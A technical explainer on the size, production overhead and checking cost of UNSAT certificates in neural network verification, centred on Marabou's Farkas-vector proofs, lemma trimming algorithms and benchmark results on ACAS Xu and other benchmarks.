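# Size and checking cost of certificates for neural network verification

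## What a certificate contains and how its cost is measured

Neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, aims to prove mathematically that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in some range, which testing on a sample of inputs cannot do. The programs that attempt this are called verifiers. The field's oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another one. A typical requirement, described in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards the one being advised.

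A verifier is a large program and can be wrong. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer write in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, and they cite several reports of verifiers that declared a false property proved. Verifiers also tend to use floating-point arithmetic for speed, and rounding errors alone can produce a wrong answer. Proving a whole verifier correct is usually infeasible, so some verifiers write a *certificate*, a record that a second, much simpler program, the *checker*, can use to confirm the answer. Many papers call this record a proof. Its size and the work needed to check it depend on what it contains, which depends on how the verifier searches.

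### The two answers to a query

A verifier takes as input a *query*, which consists of a network and a property, and checks whether any allowed input gives a forbidden output. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) represents the query as a network f, a set P of allowed inputs and a set Q of forbidden outputs, and the question is whether there is an x in P with f(x) in Q. Verifiers report SAT (satisfiable) if such an x exists, which means the property is violated, and UNSAT if none exists, which means the property holds.

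A SAT answer is easy to certify because the verifier can provide an input that violates the property, and anyone can run it through the network and check the output. A single input cannot certify an UNSAT answer, which covers every allowed input, usually infinitely many. The decision problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and no known method gives every UNSAT answer a short certificate. In the worst case, the certificates verifiers produce grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

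### Linear programming and case splits

Most of a network is linear. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values before it, which can be written as an equation that linear programming handles well. (Linear programming, or LP, finds values for variables that satisfy linear equations and stay within lower and upper bounds, or establishes that there are none.) The difficulty comes from the activation function applied to the sum, which in the networks considered here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(b) = max(b, 0). A ReLU neuron with a positive input b is *active* and passes b on unchanged; otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs 0. ReLU is linear within each of these two phases but not across both.

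A complete verifier, one that will settle any query given enough time, therefore alternates between solving linear problems and splitting cases. It drops the ReLU constraints and gives the remaining linear problem to an LP solver. If that problem has no solution, the query has none either. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, the answer is SAT. Otherwise, the verifier makes a *case split*, in which it picks one ReLU neuron, divides the query into one part where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and repeats the process on each part. The splits form a *search tree*. Its *leaves* are the subqueries that the LP solver refuted without further splits, and the query is UNSAT only if every branch ends in such a leaf.

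In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou, a verifier of this kind, and illustrated the tree with two ReLU neurons in a row. The first has input b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and output f₁. The second has input b₂ = −2f₁ and output f₂, which is also the network's output y. The verifier must decide whether y can be between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The equations have a solution if the ReLUs are dropped, so the verifier splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, b₁ must be at most 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 1, so this case is a leaf. If it is active, the verifier splits on the second neuron. If the second neuron is inactive, f₂ is 0, but the query requires at least 0.25. If it is active, b₂ must be at least 0, but b₂ = −2(x₁ − x₂) is at most −2. Both of these cases are also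 leaves, so the tree has two splits and three leaves. In general, each split adds one leaf.

Real trees are far bigger, and much of a verifier's work goes into keeping them small. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the general scheme, branch and bound, as alternating between splitting and *bound tightening*, which computes narrower ranges for the neurons' values. If a neuron's range is narrow enough to show that it can only be in one phase, the verifier doesn't need to split on it.

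### What goes into a leaf

A certificate for UNSAT copies the search tree and attaches a refutation to each leaf. The refutation comes from a classical result on linear systems, the Farkas lemma. In the form used for Marabou, V is the column of all variables, the matrix A holds one linear equation per row so that AV = 0, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds, l ≤ V ≤ u. The lemma states that these constraints have no solution if and only if there is a list of multipliers w, one per equation, with the following property. Multiply each equation by its multiplier and add them all up, which gives an expression c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. Then

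Σ cᵢ·u(xᵢ) over the positive cᵢ + Σ cᵢ·l(xᵢ) over the negative cᵢ < 0.

The left side is the largest value that the expression can take within the bounds. Any solution of AV = 0 would make the expression 0, so if its largest value is negative, there is no solution. The useful part of the lemma is the converse, that a suitable w exists for every infeasible system. The LP solver can construct this w, called a *proof vector* or Farkas vector, as it runs. Checking w takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison with zero, so the checker does not need an LP solver.

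*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) works this through on a toy network that adds a third ReLU neuron to the chain above. The first neuron again receives b₁ = x₁ − x₂. Its output f₁ feeds the second neuron with weight −2 and the third with weight 1, and the network's output is y = f₂ + 2f₃. The query is whether any x₁ and x₂ between 1 and 2 give y ≤ −1. None do, because y is a sum of two non-negative terms.

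For each ReLU the encoding also has an auxiliary variable aᵢ = fᵢ − bᵢ, which is never negative. It lets the verifier express a case split through bounds alone: bᵢ ≥ 0 and aᵢ ≤ 0 for the active phase, bᵢ ≤ 0 and fᵢ ≤ 0 for the inactive one. In the 2022 version an active phase added a new equation, so vectors grew longer further down the tree. Here every vector has the same length. The toy network has seven equations, and its certificate has three vectors:

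| Equation | Leaf | Lemma on neuron 2 | Lemma on neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2f₁ + b₂ = 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| f₁ − b₃ = 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ + 2f₃ − y = 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| fᵢ − bᵢ − aᵢ = 0 (three rows) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the leaf where neurons 2 and 3 are both inactive, the multipliers −1 and −2 combine the third and fourth equations into −f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0. The left side is largest when f₁, f₂ and f₃ are at their lower bound 0, b₃ is at its upper bound 0, and y is −1, which gives −2. It can therefore never equal 0, so the leaf has no solution.

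### Lemmas

That argument assumed that two neurons were inactive. The verifier could have split on both, but then it would also have had to refute the other branches. It can avoid the splits by deriving the neurons' phases. The certificate records each derivation as a *lemma*, which is a tighter bound on a variable, obtained from a ReLU constraint and stored with its own proof vector.

For neuron 2, the equation b₂ = −2f₁ with f₁ ≥ 0 gives b₂ ≤ 0. A ReLU with a non-positive input outputs 0, so f₂ ≤ 0. The proof vector, which has −1 for the second equation, justifies only the bound on b₂. The step from b₂ to f₂ is nonlinear, so no combination of equations can express it. The certificate instead specifies a rule from a fixed list that the checker also has. For neuron 3, the fourth equation gives f₃ = ½y − ½f₂ ≤ −0.5. A second rule, that a ReLU's input never exceeds a bound on its output, then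 leads to the stored bound b₃ ≤ 0.

The example is slightly artificial here, because f₃ ≤ −0.5 already contradicts f₃ ≥ 0 and a verifier could stop at once. The multiplier −1 on the fourth equation alone refutes the query, because y − f₂ − 2f₃ is at most −1, so one vector would have been enough instead of the certificate's three. The size of a certificate therefore depends on the steps the verifier happened to take as well as on the query. This is why trimming is possible, and it can delete both lemmas of the toy network.

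A run of the LP solver can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a vector for each tightening would take too much space. In their 2022 design, Isac and colleagues keep only two current vectors per variable, one justifying its lower bound and one its upper bound, and update them whenever an equation yields a tighter bound. These updates add nothing to the certificate, but tightenings that depend on a ReLU rule are stored as lemmas, which accumulate.

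The checker starts at the root and checks that the certificate matches the query. It then walks through the tree, checking that the two children at each split are the two phases of one ReLU, checking each lemma against its vector and its rule, and evaluating the vector at each leaf. If any leaf fails, the UNSAT answer remains unconfirmed. In contrast, the activation pattern trees of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* record only the case splits, so the checker must refute each leaf itself.

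### Four costs

Papers measure *certificate size* differently, in leaves, proof vectors or bytes. The 2022 evaluation of Marabou reports the number of leaves. Isac and colleagues (2025) count all proof vectors, for both leaves and lemmas.

*Production overhead* is the extra time a verifier takes to write a certificate, as a share of its running time without one. Elboher and colleagues point out that some of a verifier's optimisations do not work with certificates, so users have to switch them off. If the baseline run also has them off, the measured overhead includes the bookkeeping but not the slowdown from losing those optimisations.

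The third measure is the verifier's *peak memory*. The certificate grows in memory during the search, even on SAT queries, where it is later discarded, because the result isn't known until the search ends. Isac and colleagues measure peak memory indirectly, by counting the queries that exceed a fixed limit (16 GB for their larger networks, 2 GB for the smaller ones). These queries yield no certificate, so they are missing from any average of certificate sizes.

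*Checking time* is the running time of the checker. The *checking ratio* is checking time divided by solving time for the same queries, so a ratio below 1 means that checking took less time than solving. The ratio is not guaranteed to be below 1, because the checker has to recombine equations for every stored vector, including those of lemmas that the final contradiction never uses. The published 2025 averages for Marabou include both SAT and UNSAT queries for verification time but only UNSAT queries for checking time, so dividing one by the other gives a true checking ratio only for a benchmark where every compared query was UNSAT.

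### From vectors to bytes

For certificates made of proof vectors there is a simple estimate of size in bytes:

(leaves + lemmas) × equations × 8.

The 8 is the number of bytes in a double-precision floating-point number. The formula assumes dense storage, with every zero written out, and leaves out the tree structure and rule names, which take up a few numbers per node. The toy certificate takes 3 × 7 × 8 = 168 bytes. In this encoding, each ReLU neuron contributes two equations and each output contributes one, so a network with 300 ReLU neurons and 5 outputs has 605 equations before any simplification. One vector takes 4,840 bytes, and about 207,000 vectors fill a gigabyte.

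All vectors in certificates for the same query have equal length, so under dense storage the certificate with more vectors also takes more bytes. This may not hold for certificates from different networks. For example, a certificate of 1,000 vectors over 100 equations takes 0.8 MB, while one of 200 vectors over 1,000 equations takes 1.6 MB.

Sparse storage records only the non-zero entries and their positions. In the toy certificate, 4 of the 21 entries are non-zero. Storing certificates this way can change which of two is smaller, even when both are for the same query. Suppose a query with 1,000 equations has two certificates, one of 2,000 vectors with 3 non-zero entries each and one of 500 vectors with 400 each. Dense storage takes 16 MB for the first and 4 MB for the second. Sparse storage, at 12 bytes per non-zero entry (8 for the value and 4 for its position), takes 72 kB for the first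 and 2.4 MB for the second, so the first is now smaller despite having four times as many vectors.

It is less clear how sparse a proof vector can be in general. Gokavarapu (2025) shows in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that any infeasible system of inequalities in d variables has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. This bound does not limit the number of non-zero entries in Marabou's vectors, because each ReLU adds three variables but only two equations, so the bound exceeds the vector's length.

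Checking time also depends on sparsity. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one vector in exact arithmetic is linear in the number of non-zero entries of A and in the length of the numbers. Length matters when a checker replaces 8-byte floating-point numbers with exact fractions, because their numerators and denominators can be arbitrarily long. When Isac and colleagues removed lemmas from Marabou's certificates, checking time did not fall in proportion to the number of vectors. They guessed, but did not test, that the remaining lemmas were the sparser ones.

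## Marabou's proof trees on aircraft collision avoidance networks

When Isac and colleagues published their method in 2022, they knew of no other network verifier that could certify an UNSAT answer. They built it into Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou has its own Simplex-based LP solver, so they could change the solver to record how it derived each conclusion.

### How Simplex yields a proof vector

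Simplex keeps the equations in a table, the *tableau*, where each row expresses one variable as a weighted sum of others, xᵢ = Σ cⱼxⱼ. It also keeps a value for every variable, and these values always satisfy the equations but may lie outside the bounds. The algorithm repeatedly takes a variable that is out of bounds and swaps it with a variable on the right of its row that can still change within its bounds, which rewrites the tableau. Rewriting only multiplies rows and adds them to each other, so every row remains a weighted sum of the original equations, and the weights on those equations are the multipliers that a certificate needs.

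The solver needs almost no extra computation to get these weights. The method gives each original equation an extra variable that appears in no other equation. As the solver adds rows together, the coefficients of the extra variables in a row show how much of each original equation it contains, so the solver can copy the weights directly from the row.

Simplex returns UNSAT if a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, or if some row forces a variable outside its bounds whatever values the other variables take. The chain of two neurons from the previous section has a leaf of each kind. In the leaf where the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, the bounds on f₂ contradict each other, and the certificate stores only the name f₂. In the leaf where both are active, Simplex derives the row b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which rules out b₂ ≥ 0, and the certificate stores the row's weights.

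### One vector per bound

While searching for such a row, Marabou also tightens bounds by *interval propagation*, which takes the largest value that the right side of a row can have as an upper bound for the variable on the left. New bounds build on earlier ones, so a contradiction can depend on a long chain of tightenings, many of them to the same variable.

To avoid storing the whole chain, Isac and colleagues distinguish *ground bounds*, which come from the query, the case splits and the lemmas, from *dynamic bounds*, which the solver derives from them. The two current vectors of a variable x, f_u(x) and f_l(x), show how to get its upper and lower bounds directly from the ground bounds. All vectors start at zero. When a row e, xᵢ = Σ cⱼxⱼ, gives a tighter upper bound on xᵢ, the verifier overwrites the old vector:

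f_u(xᵢ) := Σ cⱼ·f_u(xⱼ) over the positive cⱼ + Σ cⱼ·f_l(xⱼ) over the negative cⱼ + coef(e)

Here coef(e) is the list of weights that builds row e from the original equations. For a lower bound, f_u and f_l swap places.

In the leaf where both neurons are active there are five equations, in the order b₁ = x₁ − x₂, b₂ = −2f₁, y = f₂, f₁ = b₁ and f₂ = b₂. Three tightenings lead to the contradiction:

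| New bound | Row used | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 | b₁ = x₁ − x₂ | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| f₁ ≥ 1 | f₁ = b₁ | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| b₂ ≤ −2 | b₂ = −2f₁ | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

The vector for b₂ ≤ −2 includes the two steps before it. Applying it to the equations gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, where b₁ and f₁ cancel, so the checker needs only ground bounds. In general, once a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, f_u − f_l refutes the leaf. Here f_l(b₂) is zero because b₂ ≥ 0 is a ground bound from the split, so the vector in the last row is the refutation.

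With n variables and m equations, this bookkeeping takes 2n vectors of m numbers, or O(n·m) space, regardless of the number of tightenings. A network the size of those in ACAS Xu, with 5 inputs, 300 ReLU neurons and 5 outputs, has 610 variables and 305 equations before any split, so its 1,220 vectors take about 3 MB. If each leaf had 10,000 tightenings, storing all of them for a tree with 12,900 leaves (the average in the experiment below) would take about 315 GB.

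Saving this space takes some extra time. The solver needs about k multiplications to compute a new bound from a row with k variables. Updating the vector takes up to k·m multiplications, because it combines k vectors of length m. Marabou does this update only when it writes certificates.

At a case split, the new bounds become ground bounds and the verifier resets their vectors to zero. Each child inherits all other vectors from its parent, and these stay valid because a split can only tighten ground bounds. Suppose a vector gives y ≤ u(x) − l(z) = 4 − 1 = 3, and a split then lowers u(x) to 2. The same vector now gives y ≤ 1, which implies the recorded bound y ≤ 3.

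### Why ReLU tightenings are different

Overwriting works because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. Tightenings that use a ReLU constraint f = ReLU(b) generally don't have this form. Marabou's checker accepts five rules for them:

- A positive lower bound on f is also a lower bound on b.
- A positive lower bound on b is also a lower bound on f.
- Any upper bound on f is also an upper bound on b.
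- If the upper bound on b is zero or negative, f is at most 0.
- A positive upper bound on b is also an upper bound on f.

Suppose f and b both have upper bound 7, and the solver then derives f ≤ 5 from the equations. The third rule gives b ≤ 5. If a split has already made this neuron active, the equation f = b is in the tableau and this is an ordinary linear step. Otherwise the verifier stores b ≤ 5 as a lemma.

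The new bound then becomes a ground bound, which vectors in that node and its descendants can use. If the verifier deleted the lemma, the checker couldn't confirm those vectors. The verifier also can't determine, when it derives a lemma, whether a later step will need it, so it keeps every lemma. The O(n·m) limit therefore applies to the working vectors but not to the certificate, which grows by at least one vector with nearly every leaf and every lemma. Elboher and colleagues warn that storing a whole certificate can take a lot of memory even for small networks, and later ACAS Xu runs hit memory limits.

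### The checker's arithmetic

The checker goes through the tree depth first, keeping a list of the equations and bounds that hold at the current node, and confirms the splits, the lemmas and the vectors at the leaves. None of this requires division, which makes the checker numerically more stable than the solver. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it is a C++ program inside Marabou. It is much simpler than the search it checks, but it still uses floating-point numbers, so rounding can affect both. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a formally verified alternative that uses exact arithmetic.

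### Results on 180 queries

Isac and colleagues tested 4 properties on each of 45 ACAS Xu networks, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou answered UNSAT on 113 of them. The certificates for those 113 queries had over 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 12,900 each. Individual certificates may differ greatly from this average, and the paper reports neither the spread in leaf counts nor the number of lemmas.

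The checker rejected 77 leaves, about 1 in 19,000. The conference version by Isac and colleagues shows how they were distributed:

| Rejected leaves in the certificate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | 97 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 113 certificates, 97 passed unchanged, and most of the failures came from one query. Isac and colleagues suspect this query is numerically difficult, perhaps because some equations have very small coefficients.

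A rejected leaf means that the stored vector doesn't refute the subquery, but the subquery may still have no solution. Each of the 77 was therefore passed to cvc5, an SMT solver (a general-purpose program for formulas that combine logic with arithmetic) that avoids rounding errors. It found all of them UNSAT, so Marabou's answers had been right and only the vectors were wrong. Each check took under 20 seconds, so the repairs took at most 26 minutes for the whole benchmark.

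cvc5 could not have replaced Marabou. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, report that it did not solve a single complete ACAS Xu query within two hours. Its speed on the leaves comes from the case splits that Marabou had already made. If the SMT solver writes a proof of its own, that proof can take the place of the faulty vector. If it doesn't, the user has to trust the SMT solver for that leaf.

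PICID is a verifier built on Marabou that writes certificates in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. It tests each vector before writing it and marks a leaf whose vector fails as a *hole*, for an outside solver to fill. On ACAS Xu, holes appear in one of 95 certificates. They are more common on CERSYVE, a benchmark of networks with 64 to 198 neurons, where a version of Marabou that writes Alethe left holes in two of its seven certificates.

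On one CERSYVE query, Marabou answered SAT, but PICID wrongly answered UNSAT and produced a certificate with holes. The holes marked the parts of the search where the mistake could have happened. The 2022 result, in which every rejected leaf turned out to be UNSAT, therefore doesn't justify skipping the repair step.

### Overhead and checking time

Producing the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, which is small given how much arithmetic each vector update can involve. The vectors may have been mostly zeros, which would reduce the arithmetic, but the paper has no data on this.

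The figure for checking time is ambiguous. Isac and colleagues write that checking was shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5%" on average. This can mean that checking took 66.5% less time than solving, a ratio of 0.335, or that it took 66.5% of the time, a ratio of 0.665. The bars in the paper's chart of these times have no numerical labels, and their conference slides give no timings. In the paper's introduction, they describe checking as usually "considerably faster" than solving, which fits 0.335 somewhat better but isn't conclusive.

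Including the 5.7% production overhead, a checked answer takes about 39% longer than an unchecked one at the lower ratio and about 72% longer at the higher. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) summarises the same experiment as showing "only mild overhead" for producing and checking certificates together. That is a fair description of the production overhead, but less so of the total.

The 5.7% figure also applies to an earlier version of the solver. The later encoding adds auxiliary variables aᵢ that let Marabou make case splits without adding equations, and Wu and colleagues found that this cut the Simplex engine's running time by more than half. If the bookkeeping did not speed up equally, it now takes a larger share of the running time. The new encoding also roughly doubles the length of the vectors at the root, from 305 to 605 entries for a network of this size.

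The figure also excludes the time needed to write certificates in a standard format. On the 82 UNSAT queries from ACAS Xu that every configuration in the PICID evaluation solved, Marabou averaged 366 seconds with its native certificates and 522 seconds, 43% more, when it also wrote them in Alethe. Isac and colleagues attribute the difference to writing the file and converting the vectors.

### The cost of switched-off components

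In 2022, Isac and colleagues had certificate support for the ReLU rules and for interval propagation on single rows. They did not have time to adapt all of Marabou's many other bound-tightening components, so they ran the experiments with the unsupported ones switched off. The paper calls the baseline "vanilla Marabou", but it says the components were off in all the experiments, so the baseline presumably lacked them too. If so, the 5.7% measures only the bookkeeping. The paper reports no run with every component switched on.

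Wu and colleagues' description of the 2024 version of Marabou gives an idea of what was missing. It lists seven analyses that use the network's layer structure to tighten bounds. One of them, DeepPoly/CROWN, runs by default each time the search reaches a new subquery. At that point, proof production still worked with only some of Marabou's features, which did not include parallel solving.

Switching such components off affects the certificate as well as the running time, because looser bounds leave more neurons with an undecided phase, which leads to more splits and more leaves. A fully equipped Marabou would probably have needed fewer than 1.46 million leaves, but each bound from the additional analyses would have needed its own justification. Nobody has measured the net effect on the certificate.

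The nearest thing to a measurement of the lost speed comes from the evaluation of PICID, which ran several verifiers on 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 90 minutes each:

| Verifier | UNSAT answers | SAT answers | Average time on shared UNSAT queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, native certificates | 87 | 40 | 366 s |
| PICID, without parallel solving | 95 | 42 | 226 s |
| PICID, parallel on 16 cores | 110 | 45 | 128 s |
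| NeuralSAT | 135 | 45 | 49 s |

NeuralSAT, the verifier of Duong and colleagues, was about 7.5 times as fast as Marabou on the shared queries and settled 48 more UNSAT queries. Because the two programs differ in other ways, this gap doesn't isolate the effect of Marabou's missing components. But Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's lead largely to fast incomplete methods, which tighten bounds without guaranteeing an answer and are hard to certify in detail. Marabou can't use methods of this kind when it produces proofs. Even if they explain only a small part of the gap, going without them slows Marabou by far more than 5.7%.

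The effect of parallel solving is easier to isolate, because the same verifier, PICID, ran with and without it. Parallel solving made PICID 1.8 times as fast on the shared queries and produced 15 more UNSAT answers. The loss of parallel solving was avoidable, since PICID's parallel version does write certificates.

The table also suggests that the 2022 averages leave out the hardest queries. NeuralSAT solved all 180 queries and found 135 of them UNSAT. If these are the same 180 queries as in 2022, which seems likely, Marabou failed to solve 22 UNSAT queries that year, and the leaf counts and the 5.7% cover only the queries it solved.

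Unsupported components were turned off except for preprocessing, which Marabou ran before it began recording the proof. The certificate therefore starts from the preprocessed query. Wu and colleagues describe preprocessing as propagating bounds through all constraints, removing ReLUs whose phase is fixed by those bounds, merging equal variables and eliminating constants. If preprocessing wrongly treats a neuron as always active, the checker will accept a certificate that is correct for the wrong query.

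When preprocessing alone settles a query, there is no certificate. In the PICID evaluation, this never happened on ACAS Xu. On SafeNLP, a benchmark of language-processing networks with 128 neurons, it accounted for 46 of the 202 UNSAT answers from the version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs. PICID's preprocessing is still uncertified.

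## Making Marabou's certificates smaller

When Marabou derives a lemma, it is not yet known whether a later step will need it. Once Marabou has refuted a leaf, the lemmas it needed can be found by tracing back from the leaf's proof vector. That vector uses certain bounds, some of which come from lemmas, and the vectors of those lemmas may use further lemmas. Any lemma not reached this way was not used in the refutation. In 2025, Isac and colleagues presented three minimization algorithms based on this observation, the best of which removed between 37% and 82% of the vectors, depending on the benchmark.

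Trimming can only remove lemmas, because every leaf still needs its refutation. The 2022 certificates for ACAS Xu averaged about 12,900 leaves, and the untrimmed 2025 certificates averaged 302,021 vectors, counting those for both leaves and lemmas. These averages come from different sets of queries and different versions of Marabou, but they suggest that more than 90% of the vectors were for lemmas.

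### Tracing what a refutation uses

*Dependency analysis* starts by multiplying out a leaf's proof vector into the expression c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. To find the expression's largest value, the checker needs one bound for each variable in it, and the algorithm looks up where each bound came from. If a bound came from a lemma, the algorithm marks that lemma as needed and repeats the procedure on the lemma's own vector.

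Marabou numbers the lemmas in the order it derives them, and a vector can only depend on lemmas with lower numbers, so the recursion can't loop. Each lemma also has a flag that records whether the algorithm has already analysed it, so the algorithm analyses each lemma at most once, however many vectors use it.

The toy certificate from the first section has one leaf and two lemmas, f₂ ≤ 0 and b₃ ≤ 0. The leaf's vector gives −f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y, which uses the upper bounds of b₃ and y and the lower bounds of f₁, f₂ and f₃. Of these bounds, only b₃ ≤ 0 comes from a lemma. That lemma's vector uses the upper bound of y and the lower bound of f₂, both of which are part of the query. Both vectors use only the lower bound of f₂, so Marabou can delete the lemma f₂ ≤ 0, which gives an upper bound.

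Users don't have to trust the trimming code, because the checker uses only the trimmed certificate. If a necessary lemma is missing, the checker uses a looser bound and rejects the vector. A bug in the trimming code can therefore make a good certificate fail, but it can't make a correct checker accept a wrong answer.

### Using up the slack

Dependency analysis keeps the lemma b₃ ≤ 0 because the leaf's vector uses it. With this bound, the largest value of the expression is −2. If the lemma is removed, the checker has only the query's own bound, b₃ ≤ 1, and the largest value rises to −1. This is still negative, so the leaf still has no solution, and removing this second lemma as well reduces the certificate from three vectors to one.

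The second algorithm, *greedy removal*, applies this reasoning to every vector. The distance between the largest value and zero is the vector's *slack*, and each lemma's *contribution* is the share of it that would be lost without the lemma. For an upper bound on x with coefficient c, the contribution has size

c · (bound in the query − bound from the lemma).

The algorithm sorts the lemmas by contribution and drops them, smallest first, until dropping another would push the total above the slack. For example, with a slack of 1 and contributions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, it drops the first three lemmas and keeps the last. This drops as many lemmas as possible, since replacing a small contribution with a larger one would use more of the slack.

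Vectors for lemmas can also have slack, which is the gap between the bound the vector yields and the bound required for the lemma. This gap can arise when a case split strengthens an inherited vector. If a vector yields exactly the required bound, it has no slack, and all the lemmas that contribute to it are kept.

The algorithm estimates each lemma's contribution conservatively, because it always compares the lemma with the original query. If a case split has already tightened the same bound, removing the lemma has less effect than the algorithm calculates.

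The published pseudocode allows the dropped contributions to add up to exactly the slack, which would leave a leaf's expression with a largest value of 0 and hence no contradiction. Such exact ties are probably rare in floating-point arithmetic. Rounding errors are a more practical concern, because greedy removal by design reduces the margin that protects a refutation from them. Isac and colleagues mention only one ACAS Xu query that failed certification or ran out of memory, which they consider consistent with the 2022 results, so the smaller margins caused no visible trouble there.

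### From single vectors to the whole certificate

Greedy removal leaves each vector with the fewest possible lemmas, but the certificate as a whole may still contain more than necessary, partly because vectors share lemmas. Isac and colleagues give the example of a vector with slack 1 that depends on lemma ℓ₂, with contribution 0.5, and lemma ℓ₃, with contribution 0.6. Other vectors also depend on ℓ₂. Greedy removal drops this vector's dependency on ℓ₂ first because its contribution is smaller, which leaves too little slack to drop ℓ₃. Both lemmas then stay in the certificate. Isac and colleagues' implementation therefore skips lemmas that are already required elsewhere in the certificate. In this example, it uses the slack to drop the dependency on ℓ₃ and deletes that lemma.

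Keeping a lemma also means keeping the lemmas it depends on. Suppose a vector has slack 1 and depends on lemma A, with contribution 0.9, and on lemmas B, C and D, with contribution 0.3 each. A itself depends on three further lemmas that nothing else uses. Greedy removal drops B, C and D, which leaves four lemmas: A and the three it depends on. Dropping A instead would leave only three: B, C and D.

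The third algorithm, *ranked removal*, would make the better choice here. It counts how many lemmas each candidate depends on, directly or indirectly, and tries to drop those with the most dependencies first, using the contribution only to break ties. It continues until no remaining lemma fits into the slack. But if A depended on just one further lemma, ranked removal would still drop A and keep three lemmas, while greedy removal would keep two.

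None of the three algorithms changes the vectors, although a different vector can make lemmas unnecessary, as in the toy query. Isac and colleagues leave the search for better vectors to future work. LP solvers can find minimal sets of constraints that have no solution, but this usually takes repeated solver calls, and doing this at every leaf would take a lot of computation.

### Deleting lemmas during the search

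Marabou runs the analysis each time it refutes a leaf, because trimming certificates only at the end would make them smaller but leave peak memory the same. A lemma is valid only at the node where Marabou derived it and at the nodes below. Once the search has finished that part of the tree, no later vector can use the lemma, so Marabou deletes it if no refutation so far depends on it.

Marabou can discard lemmas from deep in the tree soon after deriving them, but it has to keep those from the root until the search ends, because any leaf might still use them. The analysis also takes some memory, since Marabou must record where each bound came from.

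### Results on six benchmarks

Isac and colleagues ran each query on a single CPU. ACAS Xu and CORA, the benchmarks with larger networks, had limits of 16 GB of memory and 5 hours per query, and the other four had 2 GB and 2.5 hours. CORA consists of robustness queries for an image classifier with seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons. Robotics uses small controllers that steer a robot around obstacles. MaxLeaky is a new benchmark that uses a single wine classifier, which also has activation functions other than ReLU. CERSYVE and SafeNLP are the control and language benchmarks from the previous section. The six benchmarks include every one from the field's annual competition on which Marabou scales reasonably well while writing certificates, so the results are weak evidence about larger networks.

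The table compares Marabou without trimming to Marabou with dependency analysis and greedy removal. All values are averages per query, and only the verification times include SAT queries.

| Benchmark | Queries compared (UNSAT + SAT) | Vectors | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82 + 39 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 s | 66.4 → 7.8 s |
| CERSYVE | 5 + 6 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 s | 13.8 → 2.6 s |
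| CORA | 104 + 0 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 s | 1,633 → 266 s |
| MaxLeaky | 99 + 12 | 55,343 → 34,853 | 60.9 → 59.7 s | 2.7 → 1.9 s |
| Robotics | 214 + 2,126 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 s | 0.32 → 0.11 s |
| SafeNLP | 149 + 599 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 s | 5.9 → 1.0 s |

Dependency analysis accounts for most of the reduction. On ACAS Xu, it brings the average down to 59,231 vectors by itself, and greedy removal deletes only about 6,300 more. Greedy removal matters more on Robotics and SafeNLP, where it deletes 33% and 41% of the vectors that dependency analysis leaves.

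Ranked removal is rarely worth the extra effort. Its certificates are within 1% of the size of those from greedy removal on five benchmarks, and 31% larger on CORA. Lemmas with many dependencies may also contribute heavily on CORA, and in that case ranking makes certificates larger.

Trimming saves much time overall only on the CORA benchmark. Verification there takes 24% longer, but trimming shortens checking, which previously took longer than verification, and the total falls from 2,911 to 1,849 seconds per query. On the other benchmarks, the total time to verify all compared queries and check each certificate once changes by between −5% and +2%, and the main benefit is the memory that trimming frees.

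### Queries that no longer run out of memory

The effect on memory is clearest on ACAS Xu, where 57 of the 180 queries ran out of 16 GB without trimming:

| Method | SAT | UNSAT | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| Dependency analysis | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
| With greedy removal | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
| With ranked removal | 44 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

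With dependency analysis, no query ran out of memory. Of the 57 that had done so without it, Marabou solved 28 (25 UNSAT and 3 SAT) and the other 29 reached the 5-hour limit, so memory was the only obstacle for about half of them. If these are the same 180 queries as in the PICID evaluation, where NeuralSAT found 135 UNSAT and 45 SAT, then 28 of the 29 timed-out queries are UNSAT and one is SAT.

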